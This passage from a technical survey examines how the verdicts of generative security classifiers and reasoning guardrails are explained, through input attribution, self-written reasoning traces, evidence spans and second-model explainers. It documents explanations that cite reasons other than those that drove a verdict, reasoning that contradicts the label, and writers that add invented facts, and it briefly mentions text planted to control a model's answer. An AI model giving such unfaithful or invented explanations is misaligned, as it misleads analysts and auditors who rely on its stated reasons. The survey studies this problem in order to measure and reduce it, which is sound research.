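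Deleting the link now changes both which traces the model writes and what it concludes from each. If the model judges the email suspicious in only 10% of traces without the link, with a probability of 0.90, and the rest still give 0.20, the total falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.476. If we instead keep one of the original traces about the link and delete the link only from the email, the trace still describes the link, so the probability might fall only from 0.98 to 0.95. The link's attribution is therefore 0.476 if the model can write a new trace and 0.03 if it can't.

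*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates effects within one given trace from effects on the distribution of traces. Effects within a trace help a user understand the text on the screen, and take much less compute to measure. Measuring effects on the distribution requires generating new traces, but a developer needs to do this to know how the filter will treat similar emails.

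Always choosing the most probable token makes the trace repeatable but hides the problem, because a small edit to the email can still switch the model to a different line of reasoning. The switch may depend on only one or two sentences in the trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on the rest of a trace, typically those that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step. In a phishing trace, a likely example is "Wait, this could be the regular password reminder".

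### When the trace absorbs the credit

Even for a single trace, ordinary attribution tends to stop too early. It attributes the verdict "phishing" to the model's own reasoning, because that is the last thing the model read before writing it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this on a task in which Qwen3 8B had to find several items scattered through a long text. The model answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, about 80% of the attribution for the answer fell on the reasoning, rising to more than 90% as the reasoning grew longer.

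Removing the model's own words from the ranking did not solve the problem. When the researchers ranked only the input tokens, 26% of those that held the answer were in the top tenth without reasoning, but under 10% were with it. The ranking of the input words had therefore also become less reliable.

An attribution that points to the trace is correct, since the trace did lead to the verdict. But an analyst who is told that "phishing" followed from the model's sentence "the link leads to an unknown domain" learns nothing that the trace didn't already show. The analyst needs to know which part of the email produced that sentence. It might have been the link, or the footer from the company's training data, after which the model generated a sensible sentence about links.

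A generated verdict is even harder to explain when the classifier works in several steps, such as an agent that looks up a domain, reads a log file and then decides. *Tokengeist* (2026) examined multi-step conversations, though not about security. Standard attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20% of the turns that had supplied the information two steps before the answer.

### Instructions and policies as inputs

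An encoder classifier reads only the email, but a generative one also reads instructions, often a policy, and sometimes examples or retrieved background material, all of which affect the verdict. Suppose a clause in a guardrail's policy forbids help with breaking into cars, and a user asks how to open a locked car without a key. The model writes "unsafe" with a probability of 0.90 if both the clause and the question are present, and never writes it if either is missing. Shapley values give the clause and the question 0.45 each. If the developer treats the policy as fixed and masks only the question, the question gets the full 0.90.

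Both calculations are correct, but an auditor who wants to know which clause led to the block needs the first, and a user who wants to rephrase the question needs the second. Anyone reporting an attribution should therefore state which parts of the prompt the calculation could remove. Masking the instructions also creates odd inputs. Without the sentence that asks for a classification, the model may answer the user's question instead, and the change in its output then reveals little about the verdict.

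The input may also come from an adversary who knows that a model will read it and words it accordingly.

### The cost of a thousand generations

LIME runs Sajad's DistilBERT detector on 1,000 altered copies of each email. The detector has 66 million parameters, and a language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. For a 300-token email, the copies therefore take about 40 trillion operations, which is a small job for a modern graphics card.

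A generative classifier with 8 billion parameters might receive the same email with 300 tokens of instructions and write 500 tokens in response. Processing a thousand copies this way takes about 17,600 trillion operations, roughly 440 times as many as with the encoder. The generative classifier also has to write its 500 tokens one after another, whereas the encoder processes all tokens of a copy at once.

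Randomness multiplies the computation again. If each generation ends in a plain yes or no, 100 generations estimate the 0.746 from the example with a standard error of about 0.04. An attribution of 0.05 for the word "today" would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Explaining one verdict with 1,000 masked emails, at 100 generations each, takes 100,000 generations.

Integrated gradients don't solve this problem, because they explain one output token at a time. According to Pan and colleagues, the method can take more than 10 hours to explain a single answer of 5,000 tokens. Even without explanations, large language models are slow at network intrusion detection, where Houssel and colleagues put their running time at nearly 7,000 times that of lightweight models.

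### What the provider returns

Attribution methods also differ in the model access they need. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and measuring the probability of a fixed answer requires the probabilities of its tokens. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can get both. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) described text-only access as common for proprietary models at the time. Providers return different information for different models and can change what they return, so a security team has to check the exact model it uses.

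A provider may also withhold the trace or return only a summary. Nobody outside the company can then hold the trace fixed. Substituting the summary would measure how the model responds to the summary, not to the text that preceded the verdict.

### Turning the verdict back into a score

The simplest remedy is to make the generative classifier behave like an encoder. The developer instructs it to write the label first and reads the log-odds of two fixed tokens:

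s(x) = log p("phishing" | x) − log p("legitimate" | x)

The log-odds of the verdict are a single number per email, computed in one pass through the model without generating text, so every method from the previous section applies. The first-token probability that YuFeng-XGuard relies on could serve for attribution in the same way. But the log-odds ignore all other wordings, and they describe a verdict given without reasoning. If the classifier normally reasons first, the developer must either skip the reasoning trace, and so explain a different procedure from the one in use, or fix one trace and accept that the attribution will credit the trace instead of the email.

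Researchers in intrusion detection usually go further and replace the part of the model that writes text with an output layer that scores labels. This makes the verdict far easier to attribute, but Houssel and colleagues object that the model can no longer give reasons along with its verdict.

### Comparing whole answers

If a provider returns only text, the only option left is to change the input, let the model answer again and measure how much the answer changes. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for many subsets of the prompt's words. It measures how similar each new answer is to the original by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. A word's attribution is the average similarity when the word was present minus the average when it was absent. Because the model writes a new answer each time, the comparison includes the word's effect on the trace, which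 methods with a fixed answer leave out.

Shared words are a poor measure of whether two verdicts agree. If the original answer is "This email is phishing", then "This email is not phishing" has a similarity of 0.89 and "The message is a scam" has 0.22, using plain word counts as a simplified form of their measure. The opposite verdict therefore counts as a much smaller change than the same verdict in other words.

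The calculation is also not quite a Shapley value. For all eight versions of the running email, the difference between the averages gives the password request 0.3875, while its Shapley value is 0.375. The gap matters little here, but the properties that Lundberg and Lee proved for Shapley values may not hold for this calculation.

The evidence for the method is weak. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these got lower attributions than the real words. The average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.017 for a method that assigned importance at random. Random scores should show no difference, so chance alone seems to produce an effect about half as large as the reported one.

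Monteiro Paes and colleagues' MExGen framework includes better ways to compare answers. One uses a second model to estimate whether the original answer logically implies the new one, which should separate "phishing" from "not phishing". Others represent the answers' meanings as vectors and compare those. If token probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer instead. In tests on summarization and question answering, some of the text-only measures produced attributions close to those based on probabilities.

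MExGen saves queries by starting with whole sentences and dividing only the most important ones into phrases or words. One of its variants resembles LIME but limits the number of altered copies to a multiple of the number of parts, for example ten times as many copies as parts. An email of 20 sentences then needs 200 queries for the first round, while LIME's default is thousands. Another variant, based on Shapley values, masks parts together only if they are near each other. It could miss the combined effect of a password request in the first sentence of a phishing email and a link in the last.

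### Keeping the answer fixed

An explanation method with access to the model's probabilities does not need to generate new answers. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original answer R and computes its probability when random sentences are removed from the input. As in LIME, it then fits a linear formula to the results. The formula predicts log(f / (1 − f)), where f is the probability of R, because this quantity, unlike a probability, has no upper or lower limit. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining coefficients are the attributions.

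Because most sentences get zero, few versions are needed; in one example, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in other ways, including using a smaller model to choose which parts of the input to test on the large one.

The savings depend on the assumption that only a handful of sentences matter to a given statement, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked for summaries and question answering. A phishing verdict might rest on one link or equally on a dozen weak signs, and LASSO would tend to drop some of those signs. A linear formula also can't represent the bonus for a password request combined with a link.

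Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the parts of an input that caused a model's statement from the parts that support it. If a model raises a false alarm because it misread a harmless sentence, a search for supporting text finds nothing. Their method should find the misread sentence, which is what the analyst needs.

Deleting sentences still takes one pass per version. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. The total stays the same throughout. According to the paper, this takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, which is how gradients are calculated.

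The researchers had to choose the rules for dividing credit. When two numbers are multiplied, as they are throughout the attention layers, each receives half the credit. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequence with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A program that multiplies 2 by 3 first gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both programs produce the same result, and setting any one number to zero has the same effect in both, but the explanation depends on the order of the calculation.

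In a small network with simplified attention, You and colleagues confirmed the effect, and they suspect that it also occurs in standard attention. In BERT models that classified film reviews, an older method that ignores the attention weights agreed with leave-one-out more closely than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP does better in deletion tests.

### Following influence through the trace

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 pass the credit absorbed by the reasoning trace back to the input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) computes the influence of every earlier sentence on each generated one and scales the influences on each sentence to sum to 1. Suppose the verdict gets 0.90 of its influence from one sentence in the trace, 0.06 directly from the link and 0.04 directly from the footer, and that trace sentence got 0.80 of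 its influence from the footer and 0.20 from the link. Passing the credit back gives the footer 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.76 and the link 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.24. Direct attribution ranked the link above the footer, even though most of the influence came from the footer.

In deletion tests on two large sets of questions and facts, this method, called CAGE, beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. CAGE sets negative influences to zero to keep the sums stable. The explanation would therefore omit a known sender's address that made a phishing verdict less likely, although analysts weigh that kind of evidence. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction and do not claim that it shows the model's internal computation.

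Pan and colleagues use the same idea in FlashTrace but treat the whole trace as one target, weighting each token by the credit it received in the first round. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative they tested took over 38 minutes. When the model had to follow chains of variable assignments, FlashTrace found between 51% and 75% of the relevant tokens, while AttnLRP found at most 23%. FlashTrace gives no negative attributions either, and its scores measure how much information flows from a token, not what would happen if the token were removed.

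*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does keep the sign. It runs the model twice on the same fixed answer, once with the original input and once with the words in question masked, and divides the difference in the answer's log-probability among those words. Integrated gradients average many slopes, whereas DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs. For the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the line from x = 0 to x = 2 has a slope of 0.5, which, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives the correct total of 1.

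In one deletion test on Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace scored best on the other three, in which the model had to look up two, four or eight separate items. With eight items, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens contained only 14% of the evidence, and FlashTrace's contained 8%. The 10% limit may be too tight for eight items, but an email with many weak cues would pose a similar problem. When DeltaTrace scores the full answer, it also credits words that affected only the phrasing of the trace, so the result does not isolate the words that influenced the verdict.

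AttriCoT, a method by Wei and colleagues, needs no access to the model's internals. It deletes each sentence of the input and the trace in turn and measures how the probability of every later sentence changes. A 20-sentence email with a 30-sentence trace takes about 50 passes and yields a table of which sentences influenced which. The method still requires the full trace and token probabilities, so it can't be used on models that return only text. Removing a sentence from the middle of a trace also leaves a gap in the argument, so the probabilities are measured on text the model might never have written.

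For agents, *Tokengeist* traces each turn back through the turns before it. On one benchmark, this raised the share of correct sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models and two scoring methods. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) extends the tracing to models that read images, which could matter for classifiers that inspect screenshots of login pages.

Each of these methods analyzes an existing trace. For the email with a probability of 0.746, they could show how the link or the footer led to a trace about links, but not reveal the 30% of traces in which the model describes the email as routine. Finding those still requires running the model many times.

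### What the methods have been tested on

| Method | Minimum access | Tasks in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt) | Text | General instructions with random words inserted |
| MExGen (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Text | Summaries, question answering |
| ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Token probabilities | Summaries, question answering, detecting planted text |
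| CAGE (Walker and Ewetz) | Depends on the attribution method used | Listing facts, arithmetic, multi-step questions |
| AttriCoT (Wei and colleagues) | Token probabilities and the trace | Mathematics, science, logic puzzles |
| FlashTrace (Pan and colleagues) | Model internals | Retrieval, mathematics, multi-step questions, code |
| DeltaTrace (Liang and colleagues) | Model internals | Retrieval, mathematics, multi-step questions |

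None of these evaluations includes a threat classifier, and the attribution studies in the previous section concerned models that output a score. ContextCite comes closest to security, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it to find text that an attacker had planted in a document to control the model's answer. However, they used attribution to detect an attack, not to explain why a classifier had called something an attack.

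Explanation methods that work well on retrieval tests may not work as well on phishing. In a retrieval test, the researcher knows where the answer is, and the model must read that passage to answer correctly. A classifier can correctly flag an email because of the link, the footer or both, and the researcher does not know in advance which. An email can also look suspicious because it lacks a personal greeting, and methods that mask words cannot attribute a verdict to missing words.

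## Explanations the classifier writes about itself

A generative classifier can also explain its verdict in text. This requires no runs on altered emails and no access to the model's internals. These self-explanations come in three forms. For the password email, the classifier might write "phishing" and then add "because the link leads to an unknown domain". It might write a reasoning trace about the link before it writes "phishing". Or it might quote evidence spans from the email, such as "verify your password today". In all three forms, the explanation could cite the link or the password request when the footer actually caused the verdict.

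### Reasons after the verdict

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, present their guardrail as an example of slow, deliberate thinking, but it gives its verdict first. The model writes a label y for a conversation x, then the violated categories t, and only then a critique c, a paragraph of reasons. It looks for the critique that maximises

P(c | x, y, t)

The label is an input to the critique, so the critique can't have influenced it. Operators who want to save time can switch the critique off without changing any verdict.

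A critique written after the label can still be faithful. The model has access to the numbers it computed while reading the conversation, and its critique may draw on whatever produced the label, although nothing in the procedure requires it to.

Learning to write critiques may, however, change how a model classifies, even though the critique it writes about a particular conversation plays no part in that verdict. Wen and colleagues trained one copy of the guardrail Llama Guard 3 on labels alone and another on labels with critiques. The copy trained with critiques had a higher average F1 score on four benchmarks (74.8, compared with 72.3) but a lower score on BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training examples (82.3, compared with 83.7).

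The researchers also trained versions that wrote the explanation before the label. With 15,000 training examples, these versions reached 78.1% accuracy on BeaverTails, compared with 81.2% when the label came first. With 9,000 examples, putting the label first gave higher accuracy but a slightly lower F1 score. These results favor putting the label first for classification, but they don't show which order produces more faithful explanations.

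### Does a trace explain the verdict because it comes first?

When a classifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, that reasoning trace becomes part of the input it uses to generate the verdict. The trace explains the verdict only if it also strongly influences the verdict and includes the reasons that mattered.

The model computes p(Y | C, X, R), the probability of verdict Y given the policy C, the email X and the trace R. Because the email is also an input, the trace can have little effect on the verdict. Suppose the classifier gives "phishing" a probability of 0.95 after a trace that describes the password email as an attack, and 0.90 after a trace that describes it as a routine reminder. The trace then has little effect, whereas probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would show a strong one.

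A classifier's trace can strongly influence its verdict and still give the wrong reason. For example, an email's footer may prompt the classifier to write a trace about a link. Replacing that trace with a reassuring one would change the verdict, so this test can wrongly seem to confirm the explanation. If someone deletes the link and reruns the classifier, it still flags the email because of the footer, but its new trace cites the password request. By 2023, researchers had already found that general-purpose models can produce reasoning that omits the real basis of their answers.

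### Learning from a teacher that knows the answer

Reasoning guardrails learn to write traces mainly by imitation. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a training set of 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning after receiving the prompt, the chatbot's response and the correct label. The guardrail first learned to reproduce this material, then trained on hard examples using direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.84% in average F1.

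ThinkGuard's critiques came from GPT-4o and a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Both models were given the correct labels. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a chatbot has told a user how to ride the subway without paying, and the label puts this in a category that combines violence with aiding and abetting. The Llama model identifies fare evasion as theft, then tries to justify the label it was given by connecting fare evasion to violence: "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations".

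A guardrail trained on such examples has to write its trace without knowing the correct label. If it imitates the teacher perfectly, the probability of each trace is

p(R | X) = Σ_Y p(Y | X) × p_teacher(R | X, Y)

Suppose 70% of the training emails that resemble the password email are phishing. A model that imitates the teacher perfectly will then argue for phishing in 70% of runs and for a legitimate email in the other 30%. It would produce the same traces if it first picked a verdict at random with those probabilities and then justified it. The formula shows that a model can imitate the teacher perfectly without using the trace to weigh the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model works this way internally.

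Hiding the label from the teacher would remove the hindsight, but the teacher would still have no information about which features the guardrail relies on. GPT-4o would write about links and password requests, and nothing would prompt it to mention a footer. The guardrail could therefore learn from the labels to base its classifications on the footer, while learning from GPT-4o's explanations to cite links.

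*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) extends the approach to images and video and adds reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own traces and receives rewards. This makes it less dependent on a teacher's wording. But if the reward depends only on the verdict, a trace that gives the real reasons gets no more reward than one that gives convenient reasons, as long as both end in the correct label.

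### When the verdict contradicts the trace

A classifier's reasoning trace sometimes supports the opposite of its verdict. Wang and colleagues call this the deliberation-to-enforcement gap and designed ConsisGuard to close it. They treat a guardrail's output as a chain, C → R → Y, in which the reasoning should apply the policy correctly and the verdict should follow from the reasoning.

In the earlier example, the policy forbids help with breaking into cars. If the trace's conclusion is that the user wants to steal a car but the verdict is "safe", the error is under-enforcement, and a harmful request gets through. Over-enforcement occurs when the trace's conclusion is that the user is locked out of their own car but the verdict is "unsafe", so a harmless user is refused help.

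An LLM judge scores both links in the chain from 1 to 10. Policy grounding, S_pg, measures how well the reasoning applies the policy to the input. Decision entailment, S_de, measures how well the verdict follows from the reasoning. The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

If the two scores are weighted equally, a trace that gets 9 for applying the policy well but 2 for entailment, because it ends in the opposite verdict, still averages 5.5. Wang and colleagues therefore identify contradictions by the entailment score alone, counting every trace that falls below a threshold.

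In the first stage of training, DeepSeek-R1 writes reasoning for prompts and responses from GuardReasoner's training set, using a policy with 25 risk categories. The paper states that DeepSeek-R1 is given the correct label, but the prompt printed in the paper has no place for one. The guardrail is trained only on examples with a high enough consistency score.

The second stage works on the model's internals. Causal tracing identifies components that affect a particular output, typically by changing their activity and measuring the result. Wang and colleagues used it to find one set of attention heads involved in writing the reasoning and another involved in the verdict. Adding up the average activations in each set gives two "function vectors", v_R for reasoning and v_Y for the verdict. Highly consistent examples supply reference values for both. If d_R and d_Y are the current vectors' deviations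 from those references, training minimises

|d_R|² + |d_Y|² + η × |d_Y − d_R|²

The last term penalises changes in the relation between the vectors. If each vector were a single number, this term would be zero when both rose by 1, and 4η when one rose by 1 and the other fell by 1. But the vectors are averages, so the right distance between them does not guarantee that the verdict on a particular prompt depends on the reasoning about that prompt. Wang and colleagues don't assume that the selected heads fully explain the guardrail's behaviour.

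ConsisGuard with 7 billion parameters reached an average F1 score of 81.58 on five prompt benchmarks and 81.65 on five response benchmarks, slightly ahead of GuardReasoner's 80.82 and 81.22. Wang and colleagues report that both under- and over-enforcement became less frequent. Removing each stage in turn gave these results on prompts:

| Version of the 7B model | Average F1 | Consistency (1–10) |
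|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Without the teacher's filtered reasoning | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Without the alignment of internals | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 |

The teacher's reasoning accounts for most of the gain in F1. The two partial versions are almost equally consistent, but their F1 scores differ by more than five points, so a guardrail can be consistent and still often wrong. Aligning the internals adds 0.28 points of consistency, but this apparent gain is hard to interpret because the paper reports the consistency of the model before training as 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in another, which is a larger difference.

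In that other comparison, a version trained with DPO scored 9.65 for consistency on prompts, higher than ConsisGuard's 9.36, though its F1 was lower. Wang and colleagues respond that preference training improves surface consistency more than it improves the relation between the internal vectors. If so, their consistency score can rise without the internal change they consider important. In control experiments, aligning randomly chosen heads or the last layer helped less than aligning the heads found by causal tracing, which suggests that the choice of heads matters.

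The judge's instructions also mix consistency with accuracy. They lower the entailment score if the reasoning misses a type of harm or misreads the context, even though a verdict can follow from mistaken reasoning. Because ConsisGuard learns from examples selected by this score, some of its improvement may come from learning what the judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that people need to check the scores more widely.

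A low entailment score is more useful for explaining a verdict than a high one, which shows only that the trace and the verdict agree. If the trace concludes that an email is harmless but the verdict is "phishing", something other than that conclusion produced the verdict.

### Quoting the evidence

An evidence span is easier to check than a paragraph of reasons, because a program can confirm that the quoted words occur in the input. This check does not show whether those words influenced the verdict.

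Islam and Surdeanu trained LEG, the guardrail with one output layer for the verdict and another for the words behind it, on prompts in which GPT-4o mini had marked those words. Language models tend to give answers that fit the assumption in a question, so the researchers asked about each prompt twice, once why it was considered safe and once why it was considered unsafe. They used the answers only if GPT-4o mini gave the correct label both times, and kept only the words it listed both times. For "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", this left "hack" and "steal personal data" but removed "account", which was in only one list.

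This produced marked words for 66% to 86% of the prompts in three datasets. LEG was trained only on the verdict for the remaining prompts, where GPT-4o mini gave inconsistent answers or disagreed with the label. LEG therefore probably had the least help with explanations for the prompts that are hardest to explain. One human expert also marked the unsafe words in 50 prompts from each dataset. The expert's agreement with GPT-4o mini, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.44 and 0.54. Most disagreements were about how much of a phrase to mark, such as "kill" or "kill someone".

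The largest version of LEG found the marked words in AEGIS 2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, with an F1 score of 79.6. SHAP scored 45.9 and LIME 31.7 when applied to a similar classifier without the explanation layer. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that post hoc methods are less effective. But LEG had learned from GPT-4o mini's choices, and the test measured agreement with the same kinds of choices. If a classifier relied on a footer and SHAP correctly gave it a high attribution, SHAP would lose points, because GPT-4o mini would not have marked the footer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which explanation is more faithful.

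### Arguing both sides

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, object to training a guardrail on reasoning that a teacher wrote to support a known label. Their guardrail, ARBITER, instead writes the best case for calling the prompt safe (the safe hypothesis), the best case for calling it unsafe (the unsafe hypothesis), and a deliberation that compares them. It then names the "winner", either "safe" or "unsafe", and writes the label with a list of evidence spans. When it labels a prompt safe, it writes only the fixed phrase "safe prompt" in place of evidence, so the reasoning before the label is the only explanation for a missed attack.

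Llama 3.1 8B, the model that later becomes ARBITER, writes its own training traces. It receives only the prompt, so its reasoning is free of hindsight, but the winner in each trace comes from the correct label. If Llama's deliberation favours "safe" for a prompt labelled unsafe, the training example pairs that deliberation with the winner "unsafe". Such examples teach the model to give a verdict that contradicts its reasoning. An extra term in the training loss pulls the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards the correct hypothesis, but it does not change the text the model is trained to imitate.

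The loss also gives the reasoning little weight. Ordinary training averages the error over all tokens, so a long trace counts for far more than a one-word label. ARBITER's component-wise loss first averages the error within each part of the answer and then adds up the weighted averages:

L = Σ_c λ_c × (average error over the tokens in part c)

ARBITER's loss gives the label and the evidence spans a weight of 1.0 each, the winner 0.5, the reasoning and the formatting 0.1 each, and the term that aligns the internal representations 0.2. Suppose an answer has 88 tokens of reasoning, one for the winner, one for the label, ten for evidence and twenty for formatting. Ordinary training gives the reasoning 73% of the weight and the label less than 1%. Excluding the alignment term, ARBITER's loss gives the reasoning about 4% and the label 37%.

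When trained on AEGIS 2.0, the classifier was most accurate with two-sided reasoning and the component-wise loss, reaching an F1 of 87.1. With the ordinary loss, F1 was 83.9 without reasoning and only 77.8 with two-sided reasoning. The researchers didn't test the component-wise loss without reasoning, so the experiment can't show how much the reasoning contributed to the gain.

Two annotators read ARBITER's traces for 200 prompts, half safe and half unsafe. One judged that the deliberation matched the final label in 85.5% of cases, and the other in 85.0%. The winner matched the label in 99.5% of cases, so most mismatches arise between the deliberation and the winner.

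In some of the mismatches, the deliberation may have chosen neither side rather than the opposite one. The paper doesn't give a breakdown. It counted a trace as compliant only if both hypotheses fulfilled their roles and the deliberation picked one. One annotator found 31 traces that failed this standard and 29 that did not match the final label, and the other found 30 of each. These counts are consistent with all of the mismatches lacking a choice, or none of them. The training data capped deliberations at 40 tokens, which may have produced some that stop before reaching a conclusion.

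This difference affects how to interpret the 85%. If a deliberation chose the opposite side, its stated conclusion did not determine the verdict, whereas a deliberation that made no choice doesn't show the reader why one side won. The verdict was probably also more reliable than the reasoning. Deliberations agreed with the correct label in about 80% of the 200 cases, while ARBITER's error rates on the full test set imply that its final labels would be right in about 86% of a balanced sample.

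The evidence spans have more support. In a deletion test, removing them made ARBITER less confident that the prompt was unsafe.

Writing out its reasoning slows a classifier down. On one H100 graphics processor, ARBITER took an average of 0.664 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.067 seconds for a model without reasoning. The delay depends heavily on the length of the trace. Islam and colleagues cite *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), in which unrestricted reasoning made a guardrail take 170.7% longer, but limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 34.9%. The two studies used different hardware, so their absolute times aren't comparable.

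The 0.664 seconds also depends on the guardrail processing many prompts together. The same research team later measured that time with batches of 50. ARBITER took 9.8 seconds to process a single prompt, which is a long wait for someone using a chatbot.

### Reasoning reconstructed on request

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LR-Guard, a guardrail that keeps ARBITER's two-sided structure but doesn't write it out for every prompt. LR-Guard adds 32 artificial tokens after the prompt: eight for the safe hypothesis, eight for the unsafe one and sixteen for the deliberation. The model processes them all in one pass, computing a vector at each position, and then writes the winning hypothesis, the label and the evidence spans. LR-Guard is trained, with ARBITER as the teacher, to make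 its vectors resemble those that ARBITER computes while writing the corresponding text.

LR-Guard takes 0.51 seconds for a single prompt and 0.06 seconds per prompt in batches of 50. Its F1 score for verdicts was higher than ARBITER's in six of nine combinations of training and test data, so a guardrail can apparently classify about as well without writing out its reasoning.

LR-Guard consists of a fixed language model with two small sets of added parameters, called adapters. The guard adapter is active while the model decides on a verdict. If an auditor asks for reasons, the reconstruction adapter replaces it and reconstructs a trace by writing the two hypotheses and the deliberation. Producing both the verdict and the traces takes 2.8 seconds for a single prompt.

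There is some reason to think these traces reflect the decision. Training adjusts the 32 tokens for both the verdict and the reconstruction, which favors vectors that hold information useful for both. Islam and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the verdict by replacing them with vectors from another prompt. On average, vectors from a prompt with the same label raised the model's confidence in the correct label, while vectors from a prompt with the opposite label generally lowered it. The vectors therefore influence the decision, but they could do so by carrying little more than "safe" or "unsafe", and the experiment did not examine the reconstructed text.

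The reconstruction adapter can also read the prompt, so even if the word "kill" drove the decision, the adapter could write a sensible analysis of some other suspicious phrase. Like ThinkGuard's critique, a reconstructed trace comes after the verdict and never affects it. The adapter also learned to reproduce what ARBITER wrote, so its text may describe how ARBITER would have reasoned about the prompt.

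The published evaluation measures how well LR-Guard imitates ARBITER. One annotator compared reconstructed traces with ARBITER's for 100 prompts and found that the reconstructions preserved the meaning of all three parts in 72% of cases. The reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's verdict in 85%. When the two guardrails disagree on a prompt, a perfect reconstruction of ARBITER's reasoning would justify ARBITER's verdict rather than LR-Guard's.

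A more direct experiment would give the reconstruction adapter only the 32 vectors, without the prompt. Researchers could then swap in vectors from another prompt and see whether the verdict and the reconstructed reasons change together. If the verdict changed but the reasons stayed the same, the trace would not explain the decision.

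## Explanations written by a second model

In many security tools, a detector gives the verdict and a separate language model, the writer, turns the detector's output into prose. The writer may also receive attributions or outside threat intelligence, such as a list of addresses that have attacked other networks. The detector is often a small neural network or a set of decision trees that cannot produce text, and the analysts who handle its alerts may not know how to read a table of SHAP values.

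A classifier that explains its own verdict may draw on the numbers it computed to reach it, but a second model has only the information in its prompt. Suppose a detector flags the password email because of its footer, and the prompt contains only the email and the word "phishing". Nothing in the prompt identifies the footer as the reason, so the second model's explanation will probably cite the link.

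### One alert, step by step

The traffic record from eX-NIDS, a connection to port 80, can illustrate the whole process, although the detector's score and the attributions below are invented. The record gives a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, or about 71 minutes. Suppose the detector gives this record a score of 0.92, while its average score is 0.10. SHAP divides the difference of 0.82 among the fields:

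| Field | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Duration | +0.60 |
| TCP window size (how much data a machine will accept at once) | +0.25 |
| Destination port | −0.08 |
| All other fields together | +0.05 |

A program then looks up the source address, finds a history of password-guessing attacks, and puts this history into a prompt with the record, the score and the SHAP values. The writer might generate this explanation: "The connection stayed open for 71 minutes, which suggests that an attacker was maintaining access. The source address has a history of password-guessing attacks."

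Errors can enter through the attribution, because many programs calculate SHAP values from unrealistic mixtures of this record and unrelated ones. They can also enter when the second model describes the attribution in words. It might add that attackers use port 80 to blend in with web traffic, as GPT-4 did when Houssel and colleagues gave it this record. In the table, however, the port lowered the score.

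Some of the text has no basis in the attributions. The table contains nothing about an attacker maintaining access; the writer added that interpretation. The address history may be true and important, but it can't explain the verdict of a detector that never received the address. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, for example, removed the addresses before training.

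### Explaining an alert without attributions

eX-NIDS asks the writer why a detector flagged a record but supplies neither a score nor attributions. In the full version, the writer also receives definitions of the fields, the names of the protocols, the location and reputation of each address, and earlier connections between the two machines. Two experts read explanations for 50 malicious records and judged what percentage met each of three standards:

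| Writer and input | Every argument correct | Fields used correctly | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, record only | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, with context | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, record only | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with context | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The added context clearly made the explanations more accurate. But these figures don't measure whether the explanations are faithful to the detector, because the prompt contains nothing about how the detector works. Two detectors that flagged the same record for different reasons would get the same explanation. All 50 records were malicious, so the experiment also didn't test how the writer handles a false alarm, when it would still be prompted to explain why the traffic is malicious.

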